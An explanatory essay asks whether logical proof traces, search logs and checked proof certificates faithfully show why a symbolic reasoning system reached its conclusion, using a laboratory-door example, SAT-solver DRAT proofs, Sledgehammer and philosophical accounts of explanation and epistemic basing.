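# Whether logical proof traces are faithful explanations of an AI system's conclusions

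## Knowledge bases, inference engines and the proofs they record

A symbolic reasoning system is a computer program that stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules of logic to derive new statements from them. Expert systems, which give specialist advice in fields such as medicine, work this way. So do logic programming languages, automatic theorem provers and the proof assistants that mathematicians use to check their work.

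Most such systems have a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, the program that derives conclusions from them. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) described separating the two as a widely agreed design principle, and *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) still put them at the centre of the field. Because the engine applies stored statements one at a time, it can record which ones it applied.

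That list is meant to let a person see why the system gave an answer and audit its reasoning line by line, since the system can print the chain of facts and rules behind the answer. Southwick wrote that no user of a medical system would accept a conclusion without such an account of how the system derived it. Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus made a similar argument for Cyc, a very large, hand-written knowledge base.

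### Seven statements about a door

A small example is enough to see what such a chain contains. Suppose a university controls the door of a laboratory with two facts and five rules:

- a1: Ada is a professor.
- a2: Ada is a fire warden.
- r1: Professors are staff.
- r2: Staff may enter the lab.
- r3: Fire wardens may enter the lab.
- r4: Anyone who may enter the lab and is not known to be suspended is let in.
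- r5: Anyone with an overdue safety test is suspended.

Ada walks up to the door, and the engine has to settle whether "Ada is let in" follows.

A statement follows from a set of premises, or is entailed by them, when it is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. Here a1, r1 and r2 together entail that Ada may enter the lab, and so do a2 and r3 together. Entailment holds whether or not anybody has worked it out. Logicians write Γ ⊨ α when the premises Γ entail α.

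An inference engine cannot inspect every possible situation, so it manipulates sentences by fixed rules of inference, such as the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Such a set of rules is a calculus, and Γ ⊢ α means that the calculus can derive α from Γ. A calculus is sound if everything it derives from some premises is entailed by them, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness as the more important, because an incomplete calculus misses some truths, while an unsound one can produce false conclusions from true premises. Completeness concerns what a calculus can derive, so a complete prover may still keep a very incomplete record of its work.

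Soundness and completeness are properties of a calculus on paper. Programmers who implement a calculus always modify it, if only by fixing the order in which the rules apply, and they must make sure the modified version is still sound. A run ends when the engine finds a proof, establishes that no proof exists, or runs out of time or memory. For many logics of practical interest, no program can guarantee a yes or no answer to every question.

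### Forwards, backwards and by contradiction

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine applies every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until it derives the answer or can derive nothing new. In the door example, an engine that works in rounds first uses r1 to derive "Ada is staff" and r3 to derive "Ada may enter the lab". In the next round, r2 yields "Ada may enter the lab" again, and the engine discards the duplicate. Because nothing shows that Ada is suspended, r4 then yields "Ada is let in".

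Backward chaining starts from the question and looks for a rule that could answer it. Only r4 concludes that somebody is let in, so its conditions become the new goals. Two rules, r2 and r3, could establish that Ada may enter the lab. An engine that tries rules in the order listed starts with r2, which requires Ada to be staff. By r1, she is staff if she is a professor, and a1 supplies that fact. The goal is then met, so the engine never tries r3. The logic programming language Prolog works this way, as did MYCIN, the 1970s medical expert system whose printed explanations became the model for later ones.

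Both engines use the same knowledge base and conclude that Ada may enter, but the forward engine's proof uses the fact that she is a fire warden, while the backward engine's proof uses the fact that she is a professor.

In a proof by refutation, the engine assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for a contradiction. To prove that Ada may enter the lab, it assumes that she may not. Then by r2 she is not staff, and by r1 she is not a professor. This contradicts a1, which states that she is a professor, so Ada may enter. According to *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025), the most successful provers for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", work this way. They first rewrite everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". For example, r2 becomes "a person is not staff, or may enter the lab". A common way to combine clauses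 is resolution, which takes "p or q" and "not q, or r" and infers "p or r". The search succeeds when it reaches the contradiction, which is the empty clause, a clause with no alternatives.

### Rules with exceptions

Most of the door's rules hold without exception, but r4's second condition depends on something being absent from the knowledge base. A rule like this, which holds unless the knowledge base supplies an exception, is called a default rule. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter expressed the pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume". One example is that birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches or fledglings. Reiter then gave a stricter reading, under which the engine may draw the conclusion only if it cannot deduce the contrary information from the knowledge base.

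No stored fact says that Ada is suspended, but r5 might derive it from other facts, so the engine can apply r4 only after trying and failing to prove that she is suspended. Treating a statement as false because the attempt to prove it failed is called negation as failure. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) states that an engine may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The only possible proof of Ada's suspension uses r5, which requires an overdue safety test. The knowledge base contains no overdue test, so the proof fails and the engine can apply r4.

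Failing to prove something is weaker than disproving it. The seven statements leave open that Ada's test is overdue but nobody entered it, or that the dean suspended her for a reason no rule covers. Clark defends the method on the grounds that it reaches only those negative conclusions that follow from a "completed" version of the knowledge base, which treats the stored ways of being suspended as the only ones. In that version, r5 becomes "a person is suspended if, and only if, they have an overdue safety test", which the university never wrote down. Reiter calls this kind of presumption the closed-world assumption and illustrates it with a traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in a timetable and concludes that there is none. That conclusion is justified only if the timetable is complete.

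Sometimes the assumption does not appear among the stored statements at all. Reiter pointed out that many programs build their defaults into the engine's code. A program that stores animals as a network of categories will conclude that Fido the dog is not a reptile because it finds no link leading up from "dog" to "reptile", although the network contains no statement that dogs cannot be reptiles. A printout of the statements behind that conclusion would omit the inference from the missing link.

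Defaults also make conclusions revocable, whereas in classical logic new premises never stop an earlier conclusion from following. If we add the fact that Ada's safety test is overdue to the door example, r5 makes her suspended, and "Ada is let in" no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes it as drawing conclusions while reserving the right to retract them, and Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, recommended treating its results as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

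### What the engine prints and what the engine did

A proof trace is the engine's record of the successful steps that led from premises to conclusion. For the professor route it has five lines:

1. Ada is a professor (a1).
2. Ada is staff (line 1 and r1).
3. Ada may enter the lab (line 2 and r2).
4. Ada is not known to be suspended (negation as failure).
5. Ada is let in (lines 3 and 4, and r4).

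The fire-warden route takes four:

1. Ada is a fire warden (a2).
2. Ada may enter the lab (line 1 and r3).
3. Ada is not known to be suspended (negation as failure).
4. Ada is let in (lines 2 and 3, and r4).

A search log records everything the engine tried, including failed and abandoned attempts. Programmers can get one by switching on a debugger. The manual of SWI-Prolog, a version of Prolog, describes four basic events: "call" when the engine takes up a goal, "exit" when the goal succeeds, "fail" when it does not, and "redo" when the engine goes back to try another way. (Confusingly, the command that produces this log is called "trace".) In that notation, the backward search for Ada runs as follows.

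| Step | Event | Goal | Rule or fact in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call | Ada is let in | r4 |
| 2 | call | Ada may enter the lab | r2 |
| 3 | call | Ada is staff | r1 |
| 4 | call | Ada is a professor | |
| 5 | exit | Ada is a professor | a1 |
| 6 | exit | Ada is staff | r1 |
| 7 | exit | Ada may enter the lab | r2 |
| 8 | call | Ada is suspended | r5 |
| 9 | call | Ada has an overdue safety test | |
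| 10 | fail | Ada has an overdue safety test | no such fact |
| 11 | fail | Ada is suspended | no other rule |
| 12 | exit | Ada is let in | r4 |

The four "exit" lines become the proof trace, and the failed search in steps 8 to 11 is reduced to one line, "Ada is not known to be suspended". r3 and a2 appear in neither record because the engine never reached them.

If Ada retires and somebody deletes a1, the engine still tries r2 first. It looks for a proof that Ada is staff, then that she is a professor, fails at both, backtracks, and succeeds with r3 and a2. The log grows to fifteen lines, but the proof trace is the four-line fire-warden proof above. An engine that tried r3 first while Ada still held her post would have printed the same trace, so different searches over different knowledge bases can leave the same one.

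A worked resolution example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the full record of a prover's search can differ from the finished proof. The premises are that everything is P or Q, that every P is R and that every Q is R, and the goal is to prove that something is R. A brute-force prover, which resolves every pair of clauses it can, writes 21 lines before it reaches a contradiction. Four are starting clauses and seventeen are derived, and the same clause appears six times. A prover that always works from the clause it has just derived needs only eight lines. However, fourteen of the brute-force prover's seventeen derived clauses play no part in reaching the contradiction. Removing them leaves a seven-line proof, one line shorter than the proof from the efficient search, so a reader who saw only the finished proofs would wrongly conclude that the brute-force prover did less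 work.

This pruning is standard practice. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) calls the whole web of derived clauses the derivation, and defines the proof as the smallest part of it that contains the contradiction and the premises of every step leading there. The derivation can be enormous in serious use. In *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, Schulz and Möhrmann ran a prover called E on 13,774 problems with fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing which clause to work on next. They put the number of clauses waiting to be processed after 300 seconds at about 30 million. They also compared four of the heuristics on roughly 2,000 non-trivial but fairly easy problems that all four could solve, and even there only a small share of the clauses the prover chose to work on ended up in the proof. The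 worst heuristic solved 4,930 problems and the best 8,423, so for thousands of problems the order of work decided whether the prover found a proof within the time limit, but a finished proof doesn't record that order.

No engineering will entirely close the gap between the clauses a prover selects and the ones in its final proof. Suda observes that a perfect heuristic would select only clauses from the still undiscovered proof, which would nearly eliminate search, so it must be intractable to compute. Engineers can still keep a log of the search. Suda's own system does so because it trains a neural network to choose clauses, and the training requires knowing which of all the derived clauses ended up in the proof.

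Systems built to explain themselves to the public usually discard the log deliberately. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) proposes the logic programming system s(CASP) for uses such as legal and health advice. The system prints a "justification tree" that contains only the path of the successful proof. In one example, a program advises a short-sighted patient, Peter, and rejects laser surgery. Either of two grounds would suffice: Peter is short of money, and corrective lenses are suitable. The tree gives only the first. Arias and colleagues defend the omission because the answer needs only one sufficient ground, and justifying things it does not need can make the number of justifications grow exponentially with the size of the program. That is a fair case for brevity, but Peter could wrongly conclude from the tree that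 he would have got the surgery if he had more money.

Čyras and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they are symbolic. They also report a long-standing complaint that the traces of the earliest expert systems lacked information about the system's goals and strategy. In the door example, a security officer who reads the five-line trace will probably conclude that Ada got in because she is a professor. Every line of the trace is correct, yet the door would still open for her if her professorship ended tomorrow. It is therefore unclear whether the trace shows why the system let her in, or only that it had sufficient grounds to.

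## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers who study neural networks already distinguish accurate explanations from merely convincing ones, and their terms also apply to proof traces. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a system's output, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasoning that the computer did not use.

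Readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. So a security officer who finds Ada's five-line trace clear and sensible has evidence only that the trace is plausible.

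*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation faithful in the "explanatory" sense if it reflects how the system decided. The "causal" sense also requires the decision to depend on the explanation's text, which is possible only if the text comes first. A chain of thought does come first, because it is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, but a printed proof trace usually doesn't. The door's computer could print its five lines after the lock had opened, or never, and Ada would still get in. Her entry depends on intermediate results in the engine's memory, such as "Ada is staff". The printed lines are a copy of those results, so the trace needs to be checked for accuracy against them. Siegel and colleagues also note that a model could come to use words differently from people, in which case the text could mislead human readers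 even though the answer depended on it.

Some definitions of faithfulness also require good logic. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines a system's reasoning as faithful when its computations mirror the standard definition of logical validity. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the reasoning omits no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. The paper first says that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but later calls all four conditions necessary. The first position seems better, since a programmer who wants to know why an engine reached a false conclusion needs an accurate record of the bad inference. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike,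 Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats faithfulness and validity as separate goals.

### Five tests

Since the word covers several properties, it is easier to test for them one at a time:

- Validity: do the steps follow from the premises and from one another?
- Use: did the system rely on these steps?
- Dependence: would withdrawing a cited premise change the conclusion?
- Completeness: does the explanation include everything that made a difference?
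- Fidelity of wording: does the text mean the same as the formal proof?

Creswell and Shanahan give an exact definition of validity that can be applied to Ada's five-line trace, in which the backward engine relied on her professorship. A trace consists of a context C, the statements available at the start, and a sequence of steps. Each step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement either belongs to C or was inferred in an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and every i follows logically from its s. "Ada is staff" passes because it follows from a1 and r1, and "Ada may enter the lab" passes too. But the trace's validity depends on premises that it doesn't list, because of the fourth line, "Ada is not known to be suspended". That line doesn't pass if C contains only the seven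 statements about the door, because none of them rules out that Ada is suspended. It passes once C also contains Clark's completed version of the knowledge base, in which nobody is suspended without an overdue test and nobody has an overdue test unless a fact records it.

The search log shows that the backward engine used these steps. If the university installed the forward engine but kept the same printout, every line would still be valid. The trace would fail the test of use, however, because the forward engine relies on the fact that Ada is a fire warden.

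Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two systems which give the same answers must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The two door engines are a counterexample, because they would agree about every visitor yet produce different traces, both of which are accurate.

A trace can accurately record the steps a system used even when those steps are invalid. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a program in which a language model transcribes a maths problem into a fixed format, and ordinary code written for that type of problem computes the answer. In a run of 30,000 queries, one problem asked for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The code did not recognise the condition "greater than 4", so it counted zero favourable outcomes by default and answered 0 instead of 1/3. A faithful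 trace of that run would have included the unjustified count of zero.

Statement a1 fails the dependence test because Ada would still get in as a fire warden without it, and r1 and r2 fail for the same reason. Of the statements the trace cites, the conclusion depends only on r4. This does not make the trace inaccurate, because the proof does depend on a1. The conclusion doesn't, because the knowledge base contains a second set of premises sufficient to derive it.

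The distinction matters because researchers often test faithfulness by removing or altering part of the reasoning or the input. Barez and colleagues count a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test for highlighted text, in which the experimenter erases the words marked as most relevant and expects the decision to change. By either standard, the accurate record of Ada's entry would look suspect. Nwadike and colleagues are more careful, since they alter only a step that should affect the answer, but identifying such a step requires knowing whether the system has another route to that answer. When a conclusion has spare grounds, a withdrawal experiment shows what would happen if the facts changed, which the officer at the door has good reason to want to know, but it does not show which grounds the engine used.

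Whether a trace is complete depends on whether it must include everything that made a difference to the proof or only what made a difference to the conclusion. The order of the rules affected which proof the engine found, but not whether Ada got in. An overdue safety test would have kept her out, yet the trace mentions neither safety tests nor r5, the rule about them. The trace is therefore incomplete even as an account of what her entry depended on.

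An explanation can also include too much. Siegel and colleagues show that a system can get a perfect score on one existing test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because it then never omits a factor that mattered. A printout of the entire knowledge base and search log would be complete for the same reason, so a useful explanation must also leave out what made no difference. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causally important factors, not for every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, and suggests that an explanation is detailed enough when an outside observer could reproduce the system's answer from it. By that standard, Ada's trace is detailed enough for today, but an observer who relied on it to predict what the door will do after she retires would get it wrong.

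The officer may never see the formal lines, only a sentence such as "The system let Ada in because she is a professor and is not suspended." The proof shows only that she is not *known* to be suspended. If the dean suspended her this morning and nobody entered it, the sentence is false even though the proof is still accurate.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) examines the translation of proofs from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It argues that complete faithfulness is unattainable because written proofs leave gaps, and a formal version that mirrored them exactly would keep those gaps and be unsound. Translating in the opposite direction, from a formal proof into readable prose, requires reopening some of the gaps. A few missing steps are therefore no objection to the prose, but an added or strengthened claim is.

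### Three questions in one "why"

Somebody who asks why the system let Ada in may want to know any of three things:

- Why does the conclusion follow from the knowledge base?
- Why did the engine derive it? That is, which facts and rules did it use?
- Why did the engine derive this and not something else?

Either of Ada's two proofs is enough to answer the first question, whichever engine was running, and a logician could answer it without a computer. The answer to the second question is different for the forward and backward engines. The answer to the third, for the backward engine, has to include the fact that r2 comes before r3 in the list.

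Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between discovering a claim and justifying it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted how a mathematician finds a theorem with how he presents it to the public, and introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification". He wrote that the theory of knowledge considers "a logical substitute rather than real processes", meaning a chain of justifiable steps that runs from the thinker's starting point to the result and replaces the real links between them. He called this chain a rational reconstruction, and held that a mismatch with actual thinking is no objection to it.

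The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes a distinction between how people in fact think and how they defend the correctness of their thoughts, and reports long disputes over how to draw it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach's own version was less tidy, because it placed rational reconstruction between the history of a thought and its evaluation. On her reading, a rational reconstruction describes a scientist's argument without including every thought behind it. It may contain logical errors, which the philosopher criticises afterwards.

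Like the reconstructions Reichenbach defends, a proof trace drops the detours and keeps the steps that connect premises to answer, including any that are wrong. But his defence does not apply when someone offers a trace as the reason an engine reached its conclusion. If the engine reached it some other way, that is a good objection to the trace.

Identifying the grounds an engine used is like identifying the reasons for which a person believes something. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, distinguishes having reasons for believing something from believing it for those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which somebody holds it. The comparison helps even if an engine has no beliefs. The university's knowledge base contains two good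 reasons to let Ada in, and the backward engine used one of them.

Some causes of a belief are not reasons for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons for them herself. Similarly, r2's position above r3 explains why the trace cites Ada's professorship, but it isn't a ground for letting anybody into a laboratory. A trace can therefore list every ground the engine used and still leave out part of how the engine reached its conclusion.

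Philosophers disagree about what ties a belief to a reason, and their theories give different verdicts on Ada:

| Theory | A belief rests on a reason if | What supports Ada's right to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the reason causes the belief in the right way | her professorship |
| Dispositional | losing the reason would lead the person to revise or give up the belief | neither fact, since either is enough without the other |
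| Counterfactual | the reason causes the belief, or would have done so without the actual causes | both facts |

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarises the dispositional theory, which resembles the test of dependence. The causal theory resembles the test of use. Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory gives an odd result for an engine that never read the fact that Ada is a fire warden.

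Swain was responding to a story by Keith Lehrer about a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everybody believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer concludes from reading the cards, in which he has complete faith, that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is correct. The argument alone could never have convinced him, because he badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Swain agrees that the belief rests on the argument, because without the cards the argument would have produced it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards, he does not know that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

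A system that reaches its answer one way and then produces a valid proof another way is much like the lawyer. An auditor should side with Goldman, whatever the right account of knowledge is, because the lawyer will also rely on the cards in the next case.

### The argument that proof traces are faithful by construction

Advocates of symbolic systems often argue that the design itself guarantees faithfulness. A system written in Datalog, a family of logic programming languages built from if-then rules, can trace any derived fact back through the rules that contributed to it to the initial facts. *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) concludes that such systems are "inherently explainable". Bruno claims "faithful derivations by construction" for Moxia, where the code that computes an answer also emits a list of steps and a separate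 component turns the list into prose. That component has no language model and no access to the original problem, so it cannot invent a step.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The engine concludes only what it derives.
2. The trace records that derivation.
3. The user sees that trace.
4. So the user sees why the engine reached its conclusion.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting untested claims that a system is transparent by design. They would hold such a system to the same standards as any other. Researchers once described attention, a mechanism by which a neural network weights the parts of its input, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.

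The first premise is false whenever an answer can come from something other than a derivation. Reiter's example of Fido the dog is one such case, because the default that rules out his being a reptile is in the program's code. Another is Moxia, which answered 4,780 of 5,000 test problems correctly, three of them using a fallback program that produces no derivation.

In seven more cases, Moxia's code gave the right answer but could not produce a derivation for it. To Bruno's credit, the system then reports that no explanation is available. But if a derivation were simply a record of the computation, every answer should have had one. Bruno also designed the derivations so that adding one to a task cannot change the task's answer. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that checking answers would not reveal a mistake in a derivation. So the second premise needs its own evidence. That premise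 would also be false of a tool that rebuilt a proof after the run from the stored facts and rules, because such a tool might return the fire-warden proof when the engine had used the professorship.

The third premise fails when the user reads a summary or a paraphrase. Moxia's prose component guards well against invented steps, but a fixed template can still word a real step misleadingly, for example by turning "not known to be suspended" into "not suspended".

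Even if all three premises are true, the argument's conclusion relies on an ambiguity in the word "why". The user learns which facts and rules the engine used. If the engine is sound, the user also learns why the engine's conclusion follows, though the trace may omit an assumption that the knowledge base is complete. The user does not learn why the engine derived this conclusion and not another. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) gives a formal result that shows this gap in a system where one process proposes steps and another verifies them. The quality of the proposals affects which valid traces the system reaches within its budget, but not whether the traces it accepts are valid. That is reassuring for anyone who needs correct answers, but it also means that a trace's validity is no evidence of how well the system searched.

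A defender of proof traces can reply that nobody at the door cares about search order, and this works in Ada's case because she gets in whichever rule the engine tries first. Jacovi and Goldberg offer some support for the reply. They argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, that a strictly faithful one is a "unicorn", and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The reply fails when the search can change the answer. Suppose the engine stops looking for overdue safety tests after one second and treats the unfinished search as a failed one. If the database is slow, the door could open for somebody with an overdue test on file, and the fourth line of the trace would be the same as Ada's: not known to be suspended.

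## A proof that checks is not a record of how it was found

A reader of the door's trace has to trust the engine that printed it. Mathematicians and chip designers often avoid this by having the engine produce a proof certificate, a proof that an independent program can check. They then need to trust only the checker, which can be small because it doesn't search for a proof. It only confirms that a fixed rule allows each step, much as a person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. A correct checker will reject a bad proof even if the engine is huge and full of bugs, or guessed the proof.

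A checker's result does not depend on where a proof came from, so a certificate does not have to record its origin. A certificate that checks is therefore very strong evidence of validity but poor evidence of which steps the engine used.

### What a satisfiability solver logs

Satisfiability solvers take a list of clauses and decide whether any choice of true and false for their variables makes every clause true. A choice that does so is its own certificate, but if none exists, the solver has to prove that.

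Suppose the laboratory's Monday rota must obey six rules:

1. Ada or Ben is on duty.
2. If Ben is on duty, so is Ada.
3. If Ada is on duty, so is Cleo.
4. Ada and Cleo are never on duty together.
5. Dan or Eve is on duty.
6. If Eve is on duty, so is Dan.

A modern solver guesses, follows the consequences, and learns a new clause from each contradiction. Suppose it first guesses that Dan is off duty. Rule 5 then puts Eve on duty and rule 6 puts Dan on duty, which contradicts the guess, so the solver stores the learned clause "Dan is on duty". Next it guesses that Ada is off duty. Rules 1 and 2 also lead to a contradiction, so it learns "Ada is on duty". Now rule 3 puts Cleo on duty and rule 4 puts her off duty. This contradiction doesn't depend on any guess, so no rota can satisfy the rules.

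Solvers commonly log such runs in a format called DRAT. A DRAT file lists the learned clauses in order and records when the solver deleted a clause to save memory. If we number the five people from 1 to 5, the file for this run has three lines: "4 0", "1 0" and "0". The zero marks the end of a clause, so the last line is the empty clause, which is the contradiction. The file doesn't contain the guesses or the rules that led to each learned clause.

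The checker must find those reasons itself. It assumes that a learned clause is false, follows the forced consequences, and accepts the clause if it reaches a contradiction. DRAT also has a more permissive rule, which allows a clause that does not follow from the others as long as adding it cannot make a solvable list unsolvable. For example, if two people are interchangeable, a solver can use this rule to justify considering only rotas that favour the first of them. Such a step is not valid under Creswell and Shanahan's definition, which requires each step to follow logically, but the final verdict is still correct.

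*DRAT-trim* (Wetzler, Heule and Hunt, 2014) describes a widely used checker that works backwards through a proof. It first marks the clauses that produce the final contradiction, which are rules 3 and 4 and "Ada is on duty". It then checks "Ada is on duty" and marks rules 1 and 2, which that check needed. It never marks "Dan is on duty", so it skips that clause and can write out a shorter proof without it. It can also list the original rules that the proof needed, known as an unsatisfiable core.

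| Event in the solver's run | In the DRAT file? | In the trimmed proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that Dan is off duty | no | no |
| Learns "Dan is on duty" | yes | no |
| Guesses that Ada is off duty | no | no |
| Learns "Ada is on duty" | yes | yes |
| Reaches the final contradiction | yes | yes |

Somebody who read only the trimmed proof would have no idea that the solver began with Dan and Eve.

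The checker may also supply reasons that the solver never used. Suppose the rota has two more rules: Ada or Finn is on duty, and if Finn is on duty, so is Ada. The solver could still derive "Ada is on duty" using the rules about Ben, while the checker confirms it using the rules about Finn. The line in the file is the same either way. The checker in *Trimming While Checking Clausal Proofs* (Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, 2013) gives priority to clauses it has already marked, because this keeps the proof small. Some checkers then write their reasons into a more detailed certificate, which looks like a fuller record of the solver's work but partly describes the checker's.

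### Sledgehammer proves the goal twice

Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle, replaces the original proof outright. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (Paulson and Blanchette, 2010) describes how it works. When a user stuck on a goal calls Sledgehammer, it picks out a few hundred facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant, translates them and the goal into the languages of several external provers, and runs those provers in parallel.

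If one of the external provers succeeds, Sledgehammer mainly extracts the list of facts the proof used, often only a handful. It passes their names to one of Isabelle's own proof methods, such as a small resolution prover called Metis, which tries to prove the goal again from those facts alone. Isabelle's trusted core checks every step of this second proof. The user sees a one-line command that names Metis and the facts, and by default the finished document does not include the external prover's argument. Sometimes Metis fails because its search takes too long even with the right facts.

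The displayed line accurately explains why Isabelle accepts the theorem, but it would be misleading as an account of how the proof was found. The hard part was picking a few facts out of a huge library, and another program did that.

### Two hundred terabytes

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

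Translating the problem into clauses is simple. Each triple gives two clauses, which require at least one of its numbers to be red and at least one to be blue. The search was much harder. The team split the problem into about a million smaller ones, and the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The paper attributes much of the success to heuristics for choosing where to split. The resulting DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and the team published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone could rebuild it. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct.

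A machine can check every step of the proof, which is too long for any person to read in full. The evidence for the theorem is about as good as evidence gets, but it has helped hardly anyone understand the theorem better. Kullmann told *Nature* that the computation gave no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible and did not address whether the number 7,825 has any meaning.

People had made the same complaint about a shorter computer proof. In 2014, Konev and Lisitsa used a solver to settle one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones. Their proof took up 13 gigabytes. A year later, Terence Tao proved the general statement with an argument that people could read and extend.

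### Proofs that show why

The 200-terabyte proof shows that its result is true but doesn't explain why. Aristotle distinguished demonstrations that something is so from demonstrations of why it is so, and modern writers distinguish explanatory from non-explanatory proofs in mathematics. The usual example is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which equals n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses induction. The formula holds for 1, and if it holds for some number then it also holds for the next, so it holds for all. This is perfectly rigorous, but the reader has to be given the formula first and never learns where it came from. Another proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath:

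1 + 2 + … + n

n + (n − 1) + … + 1

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row is half of that.

*Mathematical Explanation* (Steiner 1978) holds that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property" of something the theorem mentions. If we change that thing and keep the idea of the proof, we get a new theorem. The two-row proof passes this test, because the columns also have equal totals for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, or any other evenly spaced list. *Why Proofs by Mathematical Induction Are Generally Not Explanatory* (Lange 2009) gives a separate argument. Instead of starting at 1, an induction can just as well start at 5 and work both up and down. If both versions explained the formula, its truth for 1 would help to explain its truth for 5 and vice versa, which is circular.

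In *Explanation, Independence and Realism in Mathematics*, Resnik and Kushner (1987) doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, and argued that a proof explains only relative to a question somebody asks. This view has considerable merit. A student who asks whether the formula could fail for some enormous number may find the induction more satisfying than the two rows. But the view does little to show that the Pythagorean proof is explanatory, since the obvious question about it is "why 7,825?", and nobody has extracted an answer from the file.

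An explanatory proof isn't a faithful record of discovery either. The two rows show why the formula holds, regardless of who found it or how. A mathematician might guess the formula from a table of examples, confirm it by induction, and think of the two rows a week later.

### Proofs found by AI and checked in Lean

AI systems now settle open problems in large numbers, and some of the results need very little checking. In July 2026, for example, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* attributes the difficulty to searching an enormous space of possible maps, since the counterexample is remarkably simple. At the time, nobody had published how the mathematician Levent Alpöge had prompted the model or what its output looked like.

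The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. In his view, a proof teaches people why something is true, whereas a counterexample only settles the question. That is too sweeping, since Blumberg himself thought more highly of OpenAI's May disproof of a geometry conjecture, because other mathematicians could analyse its argument and develop it further. How much a counterexample teaches depends on how much theory it takes to show that it works.

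Longer arguments need a checker, and Lean is the usual choice. A person or a model writes a proof script, Lean expands it into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. The script can run an automatic search, but the kernel receives only the proof it finds.

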